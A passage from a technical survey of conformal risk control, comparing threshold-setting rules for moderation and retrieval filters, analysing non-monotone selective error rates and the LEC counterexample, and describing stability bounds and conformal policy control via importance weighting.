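| 10% | 22 of 38 | 18 of 30 | 1 of 20 |
| 15% | 23 of 41 | 20 of 32 | 1 of 24 |
| 20% | 20 of 43 | 19 of 34 | 3 of 29 |
| 40% | 13 of 47 | 20 of 44 | 4 of 34 |
| 50% | 4 of 47 | 12 of 46 | 3 of 36 |
| All | 105 of 250 (42.0%) | 108 of 209 (51.7%) | 12 of 153 (7.8%) |

Including the two loosest limits makes the simpler rules look better. For limits of 20% or less, thresholds set at $\alpha$ exceeded the limit in 56% of measured settings, plug-in thresholds in 64%, and Learn Then Test thresholds in 6%.

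Thresholds set at $\alpha$ also exceeded the limit by the most, with an average excess of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the plug-in rule and 0.1 for Learn Then Test, counting settings within the limit as zero. In the worst case, a threshold of 0.05 on one commercial model's scores allowed only 23 test messages, 18 of them harmful. The plug-in rule's largest excess was 8.6 points, so using labels prevented the most extreme failures even without a correction for sampling error.

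Learn Then Test often returned no threshold, in which case the system blocks every message or keeps every document. At a limit of 5%, it certified a threshold for only 10 of the 47 pairs, partly because a test needs a minimum number of allowed cases before it can pass. At 50%, it still certified one for only 36 of the 47. A better score helps: fine-tuning one small open model raised the number of settings with a certified threshold from 13 to 31 out of 36.

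A certified threshold can be looser than an uncorrected one. On one moderation dataset with a risk limit of 15%, a threshold of 0.15 on Jev's scores allowed 69% of harmless messages, and 3.3% of the allowed messages were harmful. Learn Then Test's threshold allowed 97% of harmless messages at a measured risk of 12.8%.

#### Different denominators

The three percentages in the last row have different denominators because the settings that gave no measurable result differed between rules. Thresholds set at $\alpha$ sometimes allowed no test cases, and the plug-in rule sometimes found no threshold within the limit on the calibration set. Learn Then Test might therefore look better only because its percentage excludes the hardest settings.

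The results at the 15% limit, which Messoudi and Mansar list for every pair, suggest that it did not. In the 24 settings where Learn Then Test returned a threshold, the plug-in rule exceeded the limit 16 times and Learn Then Test once. On average in these settings, Learn Then Test allowed or discarded 73% of the harmless or irrelevant cases, moderately fewer than the plug-in rule's 80%.

The 7.8% is also not directly comparable with $\delta$, which bounds the chance that the method returns a threshold and that this threshold breaks the limit. Settings without a threshold therefore count as successes, and including them gives a failure rate of 12 of 282, or 4.3%.

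#### One split and noisy test sets

Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the method fails, because Messoudi and Mansar split each dataset only once. The guarantee concerns repeated draws of the calibration set, and the experiment has only six calibration sets, each shared by seven or eight models and all six limits. Failures on the same dataset therefore tend to occur together. At the 15% limit, the plug-in rule exceeded the limit for all five models with a threshold on one moderation dataset, and for none of the six on the prompt-injection dataset. The split also kept the proportion of harmful cases nearly equal in the calibration and test sets, which makes the two sets more alike than independent draws would be.

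Test results are also estimates. Learn Then Test exceeded the 15% limit once, with a measured risk of 16.6% on about 265 discarded documents. If the true risk were exactly 15%, a result at least that high would occur about one time in four. So the true risk may be within the limit for some of the 12 recorded excesses, and above it for some thresholds that passed on the test set.

The procedure also departs slightly from the theorem. Very strict thresholds allow so few cases that their tests can't pass, so fixed-sequence testing would stop immediately if it started there. Messoudi and Mansar therefore skip thresholds that allow fewer than 25 calibration cases, with a higher minimum at the strictest limits. This follows a similar step by Angelopoulos and colleagues. The starting point then depends on the calibration scores, though not on the labels, so the order is not completely fixed in advance.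 The effect is probably small, but an operator could avoid it by choosing the starting point from the scores of separate, unlabelled cases.

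## Risks that do not fall steadily as the threshold tightens

The selective error rate, the share of released answers that are wrong, can rise as the threshold becomes stricter. Suppose the assistant drafts six answers, and the operator sorts them from most to least confident. The second and sixth are wrong, and the selective error rate may not exceed 20%.

| Answers released | Last answer added | Wrong answers | Selective error rate | Total linear loss |
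|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0 | 0% | −0.2 |
| 2 | Wrong | 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | Right | 1 | 33% | 0.4 |
| 4 | Right | 1 | 25% | 0.2 |
| 5 | Right | 1 | 20% | 0 |
| 6 | Wrong | 2 | 33% | 0.8 |

Tightening the threshold to leave four answers instead of five removes a correct one, so the error rate rises from 20% to 25%. Tightening it until two answers remain raises the rate to 50%. The policy meets the limit with one answer or with five, but not with two, three or four.

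### The limit as a linear loss

Conformal risk control works on a loss averaged over examples, whereas the selective error rate divides one average by another. Multiplying by the denominator removes the ratio. The rate is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the probability of releasing a wrong answer is at most $\alpha$ times the probability of releasing any answer. This is the same as requiring $\mathbb{E}[g(Z;t)] \le 0$ for the linear loss

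$$g(z;t) = \begin{cases} 1-\alpha & \text{if the assistant releases a wrong answer,} \\ -\alpha & \text{if it releases a right answer,} \\ 0 & \text{if it abstains.} \end{cases}$$

At a limit of 20%, four right answers make up for one wrong one. The last column of the table adds up these losses, and it is zero or less in the two rows that meet the limit. If $r$ is the share of questions the assistant answers, then

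$$\text{selective error rate} = \alpha + \frac{\mathbb{E}[g(Z;t)]}{r}.$$

The same excess in the linear loss therefore puts the selective error rate further over the limit when the assistant answers fewer questions. An expected loss of 0.01 puts it 1.7 percentage points over if the assistant answers 60% of questions, and 10 points over if it answers 10%.

An average guarantee on the selective error rate gives more weight to calibration sets whose thresholds release many answers. Suppose half of all calibration sets lead the assistant to answer 90% of questions with a 4% error rate, and the other half lead it to answer 10% with a 14% error rate. The error rate across all released answers is 5%, so the guarantee holds at a 5% limit even though half of the operators get an assistant with a 14% error rate.

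The proof for monotone losses compared the operator's threshold with $t'$, the most permissive threshold that meets the limit on all $n+1$ questions, including the next one. Most of that proof still holds for the linear loss. The next question's expected loss at $t'$ is at most zero, and an operator who leaves room for one more wrong answer still gets a threshold at least as strict as $t'$.

The last step fails when the next draft is right and its score lies between the two thresholds. The assistant would release that draft at $t'$, for a loss of $-\alpha$, but abstain at the operator's threshold, for a loss of 0. The loss is higher at the stricter threshold, so the bound at $t'$ does not carry over to it.

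The average risk can be well above the limit if the operator compares many thresholds. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) revisits an artificial example in which the loss is an independent coin flip at every threshold except the strictest, where it is zero. Suppose the limit is 25%, the operator has 20 examples, and the true risk at every threshold but the strictest is 50%. Each of these thresholds has a 0.6% chance of passing. By the paper's formula, the average risk is 22% with 100 such thresholds, which is within the limit, but almost 50% with 1,000.

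### A finite-sample claim and its counterexample

In December 2025, a method called Linear Expectation Constraints (LEC) appeared to restore exact control with a small correction. It picks the most permissive threshold at which the linear losses on the calibration set sum to −1 or less. The margin of 1 is meant to cover the loss on the next question. With a 5% limit and 300 released answers, for example, at most 14 may be wrong. In *LEC*, Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026) state as a theorem that this keeps the selective error rate within the limit on average, for exchangeable data and a calibration set of any size.

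Their proof sets the expected loss on the next question equal to the average loss over all $n+1$ questions at the operator's threshold. But the operator chose that threshold because the losses on the calibration questions were low there, without using the next question. The proof for monotone losses avoids this problem by averaging at $t'$, which depends on all $n+1$ questions in the same way.

The proof is flawed, and its conclusion is also false. Wang, Ye and colleagues published an exact counterexample in November 2026, in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*. Several of them had also worked on the original method.

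In one example, the population has four groups. Ranked from the most to the least confident, the first 10% of answers are all right, the next 10% all wrong, the next 40% all right and the last 40% all wrong. At most 20% of the released answers may be wrong. A policy that releases the most confident answers first meets this limit only if it releases up to 12.5% of answers, or between 50% and 62.5%. The best policy therefore answers 62.5% of questions.

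Wang, Ye and colleagues calculated the LEC rule's average result with 25 independent calibration questions by summing over all 3,276 ways the questions can divide among the four groups. The selective error rate is 20.8%. The assistant abstains on everything for 54% of calibration sets, and overall it answers 26% of questions. The expected linear loss is only 0.0021, but dividing it by the 26% release rate gives an excess of 0.8 percentage points.

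In this population, the expected linear loss is never lower than −0.02, but it is 0.06 for a threshold that releases the first 20% of answers and 0.30 for one that releases everything. The losses from a few badly placed thresholds can therefore outweigh the small gains from many good ones.

The excess is small, and the researchers examined 33 combinations of population and sample size before choosing this one. The counterexample refutes the theorem, but it doesn't show that the rule usually fails. They also ran the rule on three question-answering benchmarks with four models and five limits, which gave 60 settings. The error rate, pooled over 100 random splits, exceeded the limit in 21 of them. In four of those 21, all on TriviaQA, the whole interval for variation between splits was above the limit.

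### A safe anchor and a limited search

Wang, Ye and colleagues repair the method by having the operator first find an *anchor*, a strict threshold whose expected linear loss is at most $-\eta$ for some positive margin $\eta$. For example, if the model answers 67% of questions at the anchor and gets 5.4% of those answers wrong, and the limit is 20%, the margin is $0.67 \times (0.20 - 0.054)$, or about 0.098. A separate certification set gives a lower bound on the margin that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The operator then uses a fresh calibration set to look for a more permissive threshold, but may pass at most $h$ calibration scores beyond the anchor.

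The next question's score falls between the anchor and the end of this search range with probability at most $h/(n+1)$, because the next question is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$. In the worst case its answer is wrong and adds $1-\alpha$. This gives the bound

$$\mathbb{E}[g(Z_{n+1};\hat t)] \le -\eta(1-q) + \frac{(1-\alpha)h}{n+1},$$

where $q$ is an upper bound on the chance that the anchor itself fails the test on the calibration set. The operator uses the largest $h$ that keeps the right-hand side at or below zero. In one of the experiments, the certified margin was 0.0806, the limit 20% and $n$ 2,738. The search could then pass 275 scores, or about a tenth of the questions.

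The operator can calculate every term in this condition. The result is exact control on average over final calibration sets, except for a fraction $\delta$ of certification sets. A second version of the certificate uses a stability argument, explained below. At the limits tested, it never releases more answers than the direct version.

The repair considerably reduces the share of questions answered. The table shows results at a limit of 20%, and each entry gives that share followed by the selective error rate. All the models are versions of Qwen2.5, labeled by size in billions of parameters.

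| Benchmark and model size | LEC | Repair, stability version | Repair, direct version | Learn Then Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, 32 | 99.96%, 16.0% | 74.5%, 7.0% | 77.5%, 7.8% | 99.9%, 16.0% |
| ARC-Challenge, 7 | 99.8%, 10.4% | 87.1%, 6.0% | 92.8%, 7.8% | 99.6%, 10.3% |
| TriviaQA, 32 | 63.8%, 20.2% | None | 39.0%, 10.4% | 57.7%, 16.9% |
| TriviaQA, 7 | 34.7%, 19.9% | None | 0.4%, 12.2% | 27.9%, 15.6% |

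In the first row, the model gets only 16% of all questions wrong, so it could have answered every question and stayed within the limit. The direct version still withheld 22% of the answers. Of the answers its search added to the anchor's, 23% were wrong. That is above the limit, but the anchor's low error rate made up for it.

Part of the drop in the share of questions answered comes from choosing the anchor with the largest certified margin. Choosing the most permissive certified anchor instead raised the share to 99.97% in the first row and 53% in the third. Even so, there is only a weak case for using the repair over Learn Then Test, which needs no monotone loss. With the same number of labels, Learn Then Test answered more questions than the direct version in 51 of 60 settings, and its guarantee covers the particular threshold the operator deploys.

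### Risk control from stability

Angelopoulos gave a more general theory in February 2026. It replaces the requirement that the loss be monotone with a condition on *stability*, which measures how much the loss depends on whether an example was in the calibration set.

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the operator's rule for choosing a threshold, and let $\mathcal{A}^*$ be a reference rule that sees all $n+1$ examples. Write $D$ for the full set and $D_{-i}$ for the set without example $i$. The operator's rule is $\beta$-stable if

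$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}\ell(Z_i;\mathcal{A}(D_{-i}))\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}\ell(Z_i;\mathcal{A}^*(D))\right] + \beta.$$

By the theorem, the operator's rule has an expected loss of at most $\alpha$ if the examples are exchangeable, neither rule depends on their order, and the reference rule has an expected loss of at most $\alpha - \beta$.

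To prove this, we leave out each example in turn, choose a threshold from the others and test it on the one left out. By exchangeability, the average on the left-hand side is the expected loss of the operator's rule on a new question, which is the quantity to control. The average on the right is the expected loss of the reference rule, which is at most $\alpha - \beta$ by assumption. Adding $\beta$ gives an upper bound of $\alpha$.

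For a monotone loss, conformal risk control is stable with $\beta = 0$, which recovers the earlier guarantee. The older proof therefore had two separate parts, one showing that a monotone loss makes the rule stable and the other that a stable rule controls the risk. A proof for other losses needs to replace only the first part.

#### Rank displacement

For the selective error rate, Angelopoulos adds $\alpha$ to the linear loss, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and measures stability in ranks. Sort all $n+1$ examples by confidence. Let $K$ be the largest number of places that the threshold moves when the operator removes one example. An example's loss can change only if the threshold passes it. At most $K$ examples on each side can be affected, and each one's loss changes by at most the larger of $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. This gives

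$$\beta = \frac{2\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}.$$

With 500 questions, a limit of 5% and an average $K$ of 5, $\beta$ is 1.9 percentage points. Angelopoulos states the result as a selective error rate of at most $\alpha + \beta$. However, Wang, Ye and colleagues point out that a bound on the linear loss gives only $\alpha + \beta/r$, where $r$ is the fraction of questions answered. For an assistant that answers 60% of questions, the remainder $\beta/r$ is 3.2 points. Wang, Ye and colleagues also tighten $\beta$ by counting the two directions separately, since withdrawing a right answer changes the linear loss by only $\alpha$.

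$K$ tends to be small if the score ranks answers well. Angelopoulos bounds the average of $K$ by the expected number of positions in the ranking where the running error rate falls in a narrow band just above $\alpha$. There are few such positions if the running rate crosses $\alpha$ quickly, but if it stays close to $\alpha$ over a long stretch, removing one example can move the threshold a long way.

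The average of $K$ depends on the unknown population, so in practice Angelopoulos estimates $\beta$ with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the calibration set. There is no proof yet that the corrected rule keeps its guarantee. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the estimate was 0.006 with 1,000 calibration images. The uncorrected rule's accuracy was slightly below the 90% target, and subtracting the estimate from the limit raised it to slightly above the target.

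#### General and smooth losses

Angelopoulos also gives a remainder for any loss between 0 and 1 if the operator chooses from a fixed grid of thresholds. The examples must be independent, and the loss must always be zero at the strictest threshold. The remainder depends only on $n$ and the number of thresholds, so the operator can calculate it, and it shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 1,000 examples and 101 thresholds, it is 7.5 percentage points.

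The remainder is much smaller for smooth losses. Suppose that no example's loss changes by more than $L$ per unit of threshold. Suppose also that the average loss on the sample crosses the limit with a slope of at least $s$ and stays away from the limit at more permissive thresholds. The remainder is then $L/(s(n+1))$. With $L = 2$, $s = 0.5$ and $n = 500$, it is 0.8 percentage points. The operator would have to know $L$ and $s$, and the slope condition has to hold for almost every sample.

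### A fallback that can also fail

A loss of 0 or 1 jumps as the threshold moves, so the result for smooth losses doesn't apply to it. For policies that switch from a baseline to a fallback, Joshi and colleagues nevertheless prove a remainder that shrinks almost as fast. The loss of such a policy is not monotone if the fallback is sometimes wrong where the baseline is right. Under certain conditions, the average $K$ grows no faster than $\log n$, and for large enough $n$ the average risk is at most

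$$\alpha + C\,\frac{\log(n+1)}{n+1}.$$

The proof sorts the cases by their score, which estimates how much switching to the fallback would reduce the risk, and treats them as a random walk. The walk goes up by one at a case where only the baseline causes a loss, down by one where only the fallback does, and stays level otherwise. It therefore tracks how the number of losses changes as the threshold moves, and the chosen threshold is the last point where the walk crosses the limit. Removing one case shifts the walk by at most one, so the threshold can move far only if the walk has almost no net change over a long stretch.

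A *drift condition* makes long stretches of this kind unlikely. It requires switching to reduce the true risk by at least $cz^b$ on average among cases with a score of $z$, for some constants $c > 0$ and $b \ge 0$. The score can misjudge the size of the benefit, but switching must help on average wherever the score predicts a benefit. A score equal to the true benefit meets the condition. The theorem also assumes independent examples, a continuous score, a fallback whose risk is below the limit and a baseline whose risk is above it.

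Because the constant $C$ depends on the unknown population, the theorem gives the rate at which the excess disappears, but not its size for a given calibration set. Joshi and colleagues did not check whether the drift condition held in their experiment on routing questions to a larger language model. The measured error rates still matched the limits of 25%, 30% and 35% to the nearest percentage point.

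If the fallback never causes a loss, switching more cases can only remove losses, so the walk never goes down. The loss is therefore monotone, and conformal risk control gives exact control under exchangeability alone. In the experiment on chest radiographs, the loss from ordering additional tests is at most 6 on the paper's scale, whatever the diagnosis, so additional testing is a completely safe fallback if only losses of 7 or more count as violations. Switching 6% of cases reduced the violation rate from the baseline's 4% to the limit of 2%.

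Abstention is just as safe if the limit applies to the error rate over all questions. It does not restore exact control of the selective error rate, which counts only answered questions, because replacing a right answer with an abstention raises the linear loss from $-\alpha$ to 0.

### Monotone envelopes and finite grids

The original proof also works if the operator replaces each example's loss at a given threshold with the largest loss it has at that threshold or any stricter one. The new loss is monotone and never smaller than the original, so conformal risk control gives exact control on average.

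This makes the rule useless for the selective error rate. A right answer has a linear loss of 0 at any threshold strict enough to withhold it, so its new loss is also 0 when the assistant releases it. Right answers therefore can't offset wrong ones or conformal risk control's hypothetical worst-case example, and the assistant always abstains.

A milder method makes the average monotone instead of each loss. The operator calculates the average linear loss at each threshold and accepts a threshold only if the average is within the limit there and at every stricter threshold. In the list of six answers, this rule releases only the first, whereas the plug-in rule releases five. In the four-group population, it would answer 12.5% of questions even with unlimited data, compared with 62.5% for the best policy. It also controls the risk only in the limit of large $n$ and does not bound the excess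 for a particular calibration set.

Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, combine this method with a safety margin that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. With a limit of 15%, they report answering 46% of the questions on CoQA, a conversational benchmark, and 59% on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions. The average error rates were 14.3% and 13.8%.

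However, the rule as printed cannot produce these figures if all the scores are different. From the first answer onward, it requires the sum of the linear losses, divided by $n$, to be at most $-(1-\alpha)/(n+1)$. One right answer lowers this quantity only to $-\alpha/n$, which is not low enough at a limit of 15%, so the rule would always abstain. The reported results must depend on tied scores or on a different version of the rule, so they are weak evidence for the published rule.

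#### An explicit remainder

Aldirawi and colleagues leave the loss unchanged and account for the error that comes from comparing several thresholds. For independent examples, a loss between 0 and 1, and a list of $m$ thresholds fixed in advance, conformal risk control has an average risk of at most $\alpha + D$, where

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2m)}{2n}} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n\log(2m)}}.$$

$D$ is computable but large. With 100 thresholds, it is 8.0 percentage points for 500 examples, 5.6 for 1,000 and 1.8 for 10,000. Reducing it to one point takes about 32,000 examples. Doubling the number of thresholds barely changes it. Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that the excess is of order $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$ for some populations, so a better analysis of the same rule could not improve the rate, though a different rule might.

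The theorem also requires the last threshold on the list, which the operator uses if no other passes, to have a true risk within the limit. The operator can remove the remainder by aiming for $\alpha - D$ instead of $\alpha$, but the last threshold must then meet this lower limit. For the selective error rate, abstaining on everything no longer qualifies, because its expected linear loss is exactly zero. The operator needs a last threshold with a proven reserve, as in the repair of LEC.

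An experiment on detecting objects in photographs shows the trade-off between staying within the risk limit and reporting few objects. The loss combined the share of objects missed with a penalty for reporting too many, and the limit was 33%. With 2,500 calibration photographs and 200 thresholds, ordinary conformal risk control exceeded the limit in about 48% of random splits, and the bootstrap correction still exceeded it in 45%. Making each loss monotone cut this to 2%, but the system then reported 12.6 objects per photograph instead of 5.1. Aiming for $\alpha - D$ cut it to 1%, with 8.7 objects per photograph. The theorem probably does not cover the $\alpha - D$ result, because the measured risk at the last threshold was about 32%, above the target of about 29%.

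The approaches differ in how much risk above the limit they allow on average, and in whether an operator can calculate that amount:

| Approach | Average risk | Can the operator calculate the remainder? |
|---|---|---|
| Making each loss monotone | Exact control | No remainder |
| Fallback that never causes a loss | Exact control | No remainder |
| Repaired LEC | Exact control if the certified margin is valid | No remainder |
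| Stability of the selective error rate | Limit plus $\beta/r$ | Only a bootstrap estimate, without a guarantee |
| Stability on a grid, any bounded loss | Limit plus roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ | Yes |
| Stability of smooth losses | Limit plus $L/(s(n+1))$ | Only if $L$ and $s$ are known |
| Fallible fallback with drift condition | Limit plus order $\log n/n$ | No |
| Finite grid with remainder $D$ | Limit plus $D$, or exact control with a safe enough last threshold | Yes |
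| Making the average monotone | Control only as $n$ grows without limit | No |

### The share of false claims in an answer

Systems that filter an answer claim by claim have the same difficulty if the user limits the share of retained claims that are false. The loss used earlier for such filters was 1 if any false claim remained, so it never rose as the filter became stricter, but the share of false claims can rise. If a medical answer contains five claims and one gives the wrong dose, 20% of the claims are false. Deleting a true claim raises the share to 25%, while deleting the wrong dose reduces it to zero.

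The operator computes this loss as a ratio within each answer, then averages it over answers. It lies between 0 and 1, and the operator can define it as zero when the filter deletes every claim. The remainders for bounded losses on a grid therefore apply directly, without dividing by a release rate, and a threshold that deletes every claim serves as the safe last one.

Here too, making each loss monotone can force the operator to use a stricter threshold. Suppose the highest-scoring claim in an answer is false. When only that claim remains, the share of false claims is 100%, so the monotone version of the loss is 1 at every threshold that keeps the claim, however many true claims the answer also contains. If this happens in 8% of answers, the operator can meet a 5% limit only with a threshold strict enough to remove every claim from many of those answers.

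Angelopoulos tested a loss of the same form on gut images, measuring the share of pixels marked as polyp that were not part of one. With 500 calibration images, the bootstrap estimate of $\beta$ was only 0.00007, and correcting for it made almost no visible difference. An image contains many pixels, so the share changes smoothly as the threshold moves. In an answer with five claims, deleting one claim can change the share by 20 percentage points, so an operator who filters text should not count on $\beta$ being this small.

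## Thresholds that change which outputs a model produces

In the policies considered so far, the threshold determines what the system does with a draft the model has already written. The drafts are the same at every threshold, so the operator can use one set of labels to work out what would have happened at any threshold. This no longer works when the operator fine-tunes the assistant to give more useful answers, because the new version writes different answers and the operator has labels only for answers from the old version, the safe policy. The threshold now sets how far the assistant may move from the old version towards the new one.

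Suppose the assistant can answer any question briefly or in detail. Brief answers are wrong 2% of the time and detailed ones 8%, but users prefer detail. The safe policy answers in detail 10% of the time, whatever the question, so its true risk is $0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 8\% = 2.6\%$. The fine-tuned policy answers in detail 91% of the time and has a true risk of 7.5%. With a risk limit of 5%, the best compromise is to answer half of all questions in detail. The operator doesn't know the two error rates, and the average loss on the safe policy's answers stays near 2.6% however far the operator plans to move toward the fine-tuned policy.

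### Reweighting the safe policy's answers

The labelled data do include detailed answers, but in the wrong proportion. *Importance weighting* corrects the proportion. Write $\pi_0(a \mid x)$ for the probability that the safe policy gives output $a$ to question $x$, $\pi(a \mid x)$ for the same probability under the new policy, and $\ell(x,a)$ for the loss. The new policy's true risk is

$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_X\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid X)\,\ell(X,a)\right] = \mathbb{E}_X\left[\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid X)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid X)}{\pi_0(a \mid X)}\,\ell(X,a)\right].$$

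The second expression multiplies and divides each term by $\pi_0(a \mid X)$, which makes it an average over the safe policy's outputs, with each loss weighted by $w = \pi/\pi_0$. The safe policy must have some chance of producing every output that the new policy can produce, because weighting can't account for outputs that never appear in the data.

In the example, a detailed answer has a weight of 0.91/0.10 = 9.1 and a brief one has a weight of 0.09/0.90 = 0.1. Suppose the 500 labelled answers match the true proportions exactly, with 9 wrong among 450 brief answers and 4 wrong among 50 detailed ones. The weighted average loss, calculated without running the new policy, is $(9 \times 0.1 + 4 \times 9.1)/500 = 7.5\%$, which equals the new policy's true risk.

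*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) distinguishes two versions of this estimate. Dividing by the number of examples gives an unbiased estimate but requires exact probabilities. Dividing by the sum of the weights also works when the operator knows the probabilities only up to a constant factor. Here the weights add up to 500, the number of examples, so the two versions agree.

### How weights reduce the information in a sample

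The four wrong detailed answers contribute 36.4 of the 37.3 in the numerator, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the 50 detailed answers. The *effective sample size* measures this loss of information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{500^2}{50 \times 9.1^2 + 450 \times 0.1^2} \approx 60.$$

*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives the formula by finding how many direct draws from the new policy would give an equally precise estimate. The derivation assumes that how far an example deviates from the average is unrelated to its weight. In the example the two are related, because detailed answers have larger weights and are also wrong more often. A direct calculation gives 57 draws instead of 60, so the approximation is close here. The standard deviation of the estimated risk is about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2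 for 500 labelled answers from the new policy.

*Inference with finite time series II* (2025) calls the formula a useful heuristic, but it can fail completely in small samples. If the operator has only 20 labelled answers, there is a 12% chance that none is detailed. All 20 weights are then 0.1, and the formula gives an effective sample size of 20, although the sample contains no information about detailed answers, which make up 91% of what the new policy would write.

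The operator can thin the sample instead of weighting it, by keeping each answer with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. This keeps all 50 detailed answers and about five of the 450 brief ones. These roughly 55 answers are distributed like independent answers from the new policy, so the methods for unweighted data apply to them. *Inference with finite time series II* shows that, on average, thinning never leaves more examples than the effective sample size.

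### Conformal Policy Control

Prinster and colleagues use the weights to choose a policy between the safe one and the new one. For a cap $\beta$, the method first limits each output's probability to $\beta$ times its probability under the safe policy, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid x) = \frac{\min\left(\pi(a \mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\right)}{\psi(\beta)}.$$

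Here $\psi(\beta)$ is the sum of the capped probabilities. With $\beta = 0.9$, the cap leaves brief answers at 0.09 and lowers detailed ones from 0.91 to 0.09. The sum is 0.18, so after rescaling each kind has a probability of one half. A detailed answer is then five times as likely as under the safe policy. The ratio between the deployed policy and the safe one can therefore exceed $\beta$, and its bound is $\beta/\psi(\beta)$.

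Next, the operator weights each labelled answer by $w_i = \pi_\beta/\pi_0$ and adds one imaginary example with the worst possible loss $B$, as in conformal risk control. The next output might be one that $\pi_\beta$ strongly favours, so the imaginary example gets the largest weight any output could have, $w_{\max}$. The cap passes if

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i + w_{\max} B}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\max}} \le \alpha.$$

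If all weights are 1, this is the ordinary rule with $n+1$ in the denominator. The operator starts from a very small cap, which gives the safe policy, and raises it until the left side reaches $\alpha$. With the 500 labelled answers from the example, this happens at a cap of about 0.55:

| Cap $\beta$ | Answers in detail | Effective sample size | Worst-case term | Estimated risk, including that term | True risk |
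|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 10% | 500 | 0.2 points | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 400 | 0.5 points | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| 0.55 | 38% | 268 | 0.8 points | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 180 | 1.0 points | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| 9.1 or more | 91% | 60 | 1.8 points | 9.1% | 7.5% |

For the new policy, the imaginary example takes up 1.8 percentage points (9.1/509.1) of the 5% limit, compared with 0.2 points for unweighted data. Moving away from the safe policy therefore makes the estimate noisier and the safety margin larger.

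The search has to stop at the first cap that fails, even if a larger one would pass. A capped policy can be much riskier than both of the policies it lies between. Suppose the safe policy produces outputs A, B and C with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, the new policy produces them with probabilities of 1%, 15% and 84%, and only B is harmful, so the risks are 10% and 15%. With $\beta = 1.5$, the cap cuts C to 15% and leaves B at 15%, and after rescaling B has a probability of 48%. With a risk limit of 20%, the search would stop well before $\beta = 1.5$ and never reach the new policy, although the new policy is within the limit.

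#### Sampling from the capped policy

A language model has too many possible answers to sum their capped probabilities. *Rejection sampling* avoids the sum when the model is used. The assistant drafts an answer from the new policy, accepts it with probability $\min(1, \beta\pi_0/\pi)$, and otherwise discards it and drafts another. At $\beta = 0.55$ it accepts every brief answer and 6% of the detailed ones, so it needs about seven drafts per accepted answer.

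The drafts can also come from the safe policy, with an acceptance probability of $\min(1, \pi/(\beta\pi_0))$. This takes about four drafts in the example. Prinster and colleagues recommend drafting from the safe policy when the cap is small. When the cap is large, they recommend drafting from the new policy, because most of its answers are then acceptable. Either way, the operator can change the risk limit without retraining the model, but every question requires extra computation.

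Choosing the cap still requires $\psi(\beta)$. The operator can estimate it by averaging $\min(1, \beta\pi_0/\pi)$ over fresh drafts from the new policy, which need no labels. This average is also the share of those drafts that the assistant would accept.

### The guarantee and its remainder

The theorem bounds the expected loss of the next output:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] \le \alpha + \max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon.$$

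The remainder depends on stability. Here $\varepsilon$ bounds the expected relative change in the chosen cap when the operator leaves one example rather than another out of the full collection, which includes the next output. The theorem assumes the following:

- The safe policy's true risk is at most $\alpha$.
- Every loss lies between 0 and a known finite $B$.
- Any output that is possible under one policy is possible under all of them, and the ratio $\pi/\pi_0$ never falls below some positive number.
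- Some cap passes the test on every calibration set, which means that at least the safe policy passes.
- The weights are exact, including the largest one.
- The labelled answers used for calibration played no part in training the new policy.
- The questions and the way losses arise stay the same after deployment.

The proof follows the one for conformal risk control, except that the examples are not all equally likely to be the new one. Given the full collection of examples, including the new one, each has a probability of being new that is proportional to its weight, so outputs that the deployed policy favours are more likely to be new. For any cap fixed by the collection as a whole, the expected loss is therefore the weighted average, which is within the limit at every cap up to the largest one that passes on the full collection. The operator's cap is never larger than that, because it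 allows for the worst loss and the largest weight.

But the operator's cap also depends on which example is missing from the calibration set, so the last step requires the policy to change smoothly with the cap. If $\beta$ doubles, each capped probability grows by a factor between 1 and 2, and so does their sum $\psi(\beta)$. Rescaling divides each capped probability by this sum, so no output's final probability can more than double or fall by more than half. This smoothness follows from how the operator builds the policy. For losses that depend directly on a threshold, the operator has to assume smoothness, because it is a property of the outside world.

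Stability doesn't follow in the same way. In the example, turning one of the four wrong detailed answers into a right one raises the cap from 0.55 to 0.93, a relative change of 69%. If 3% of swaps had this effect and the rest had none, the remainder would be $0.95 \times 0.03 \times 0.69$, or about 2 percentage points on a limit of 5%. The theorem allows the risk to exceed the limit by an amount the operator doesn't know, although the paper's abstract describes the method as "provably enforcing the user's declared risk tolerance". For losses that depend directly on a threshold, Prinster and colleagues give a stricter limit that removes the remainder if the operator knows how fast the losses can change. They say an analogous result holds for policies but don't spell it out.

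The average true risk can be much lower than the bound. Suppose the sample always has 50 detailed answers and nine wrong brief ones, and only the number of wrong detailed answers varies. The average true risk of the chosen policy is then 4.8%, within the limit. The assistant answers 38% of questions in detail when the number of wrong detailed answers is as expected, 51% when it is one lower, and 30% when it is one higher. But in 23% of samples there are at most two wrong detailed answers, and the true risk is 6.6% or higher. In 8% of samples there is at most one, and the operator deploys the new policy without any restriction. For this reason, *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) proposes controlling risk with high probability instead of on average, though its guarantee is asymptotic and so holds only approximately for finite samples.

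### Experiments

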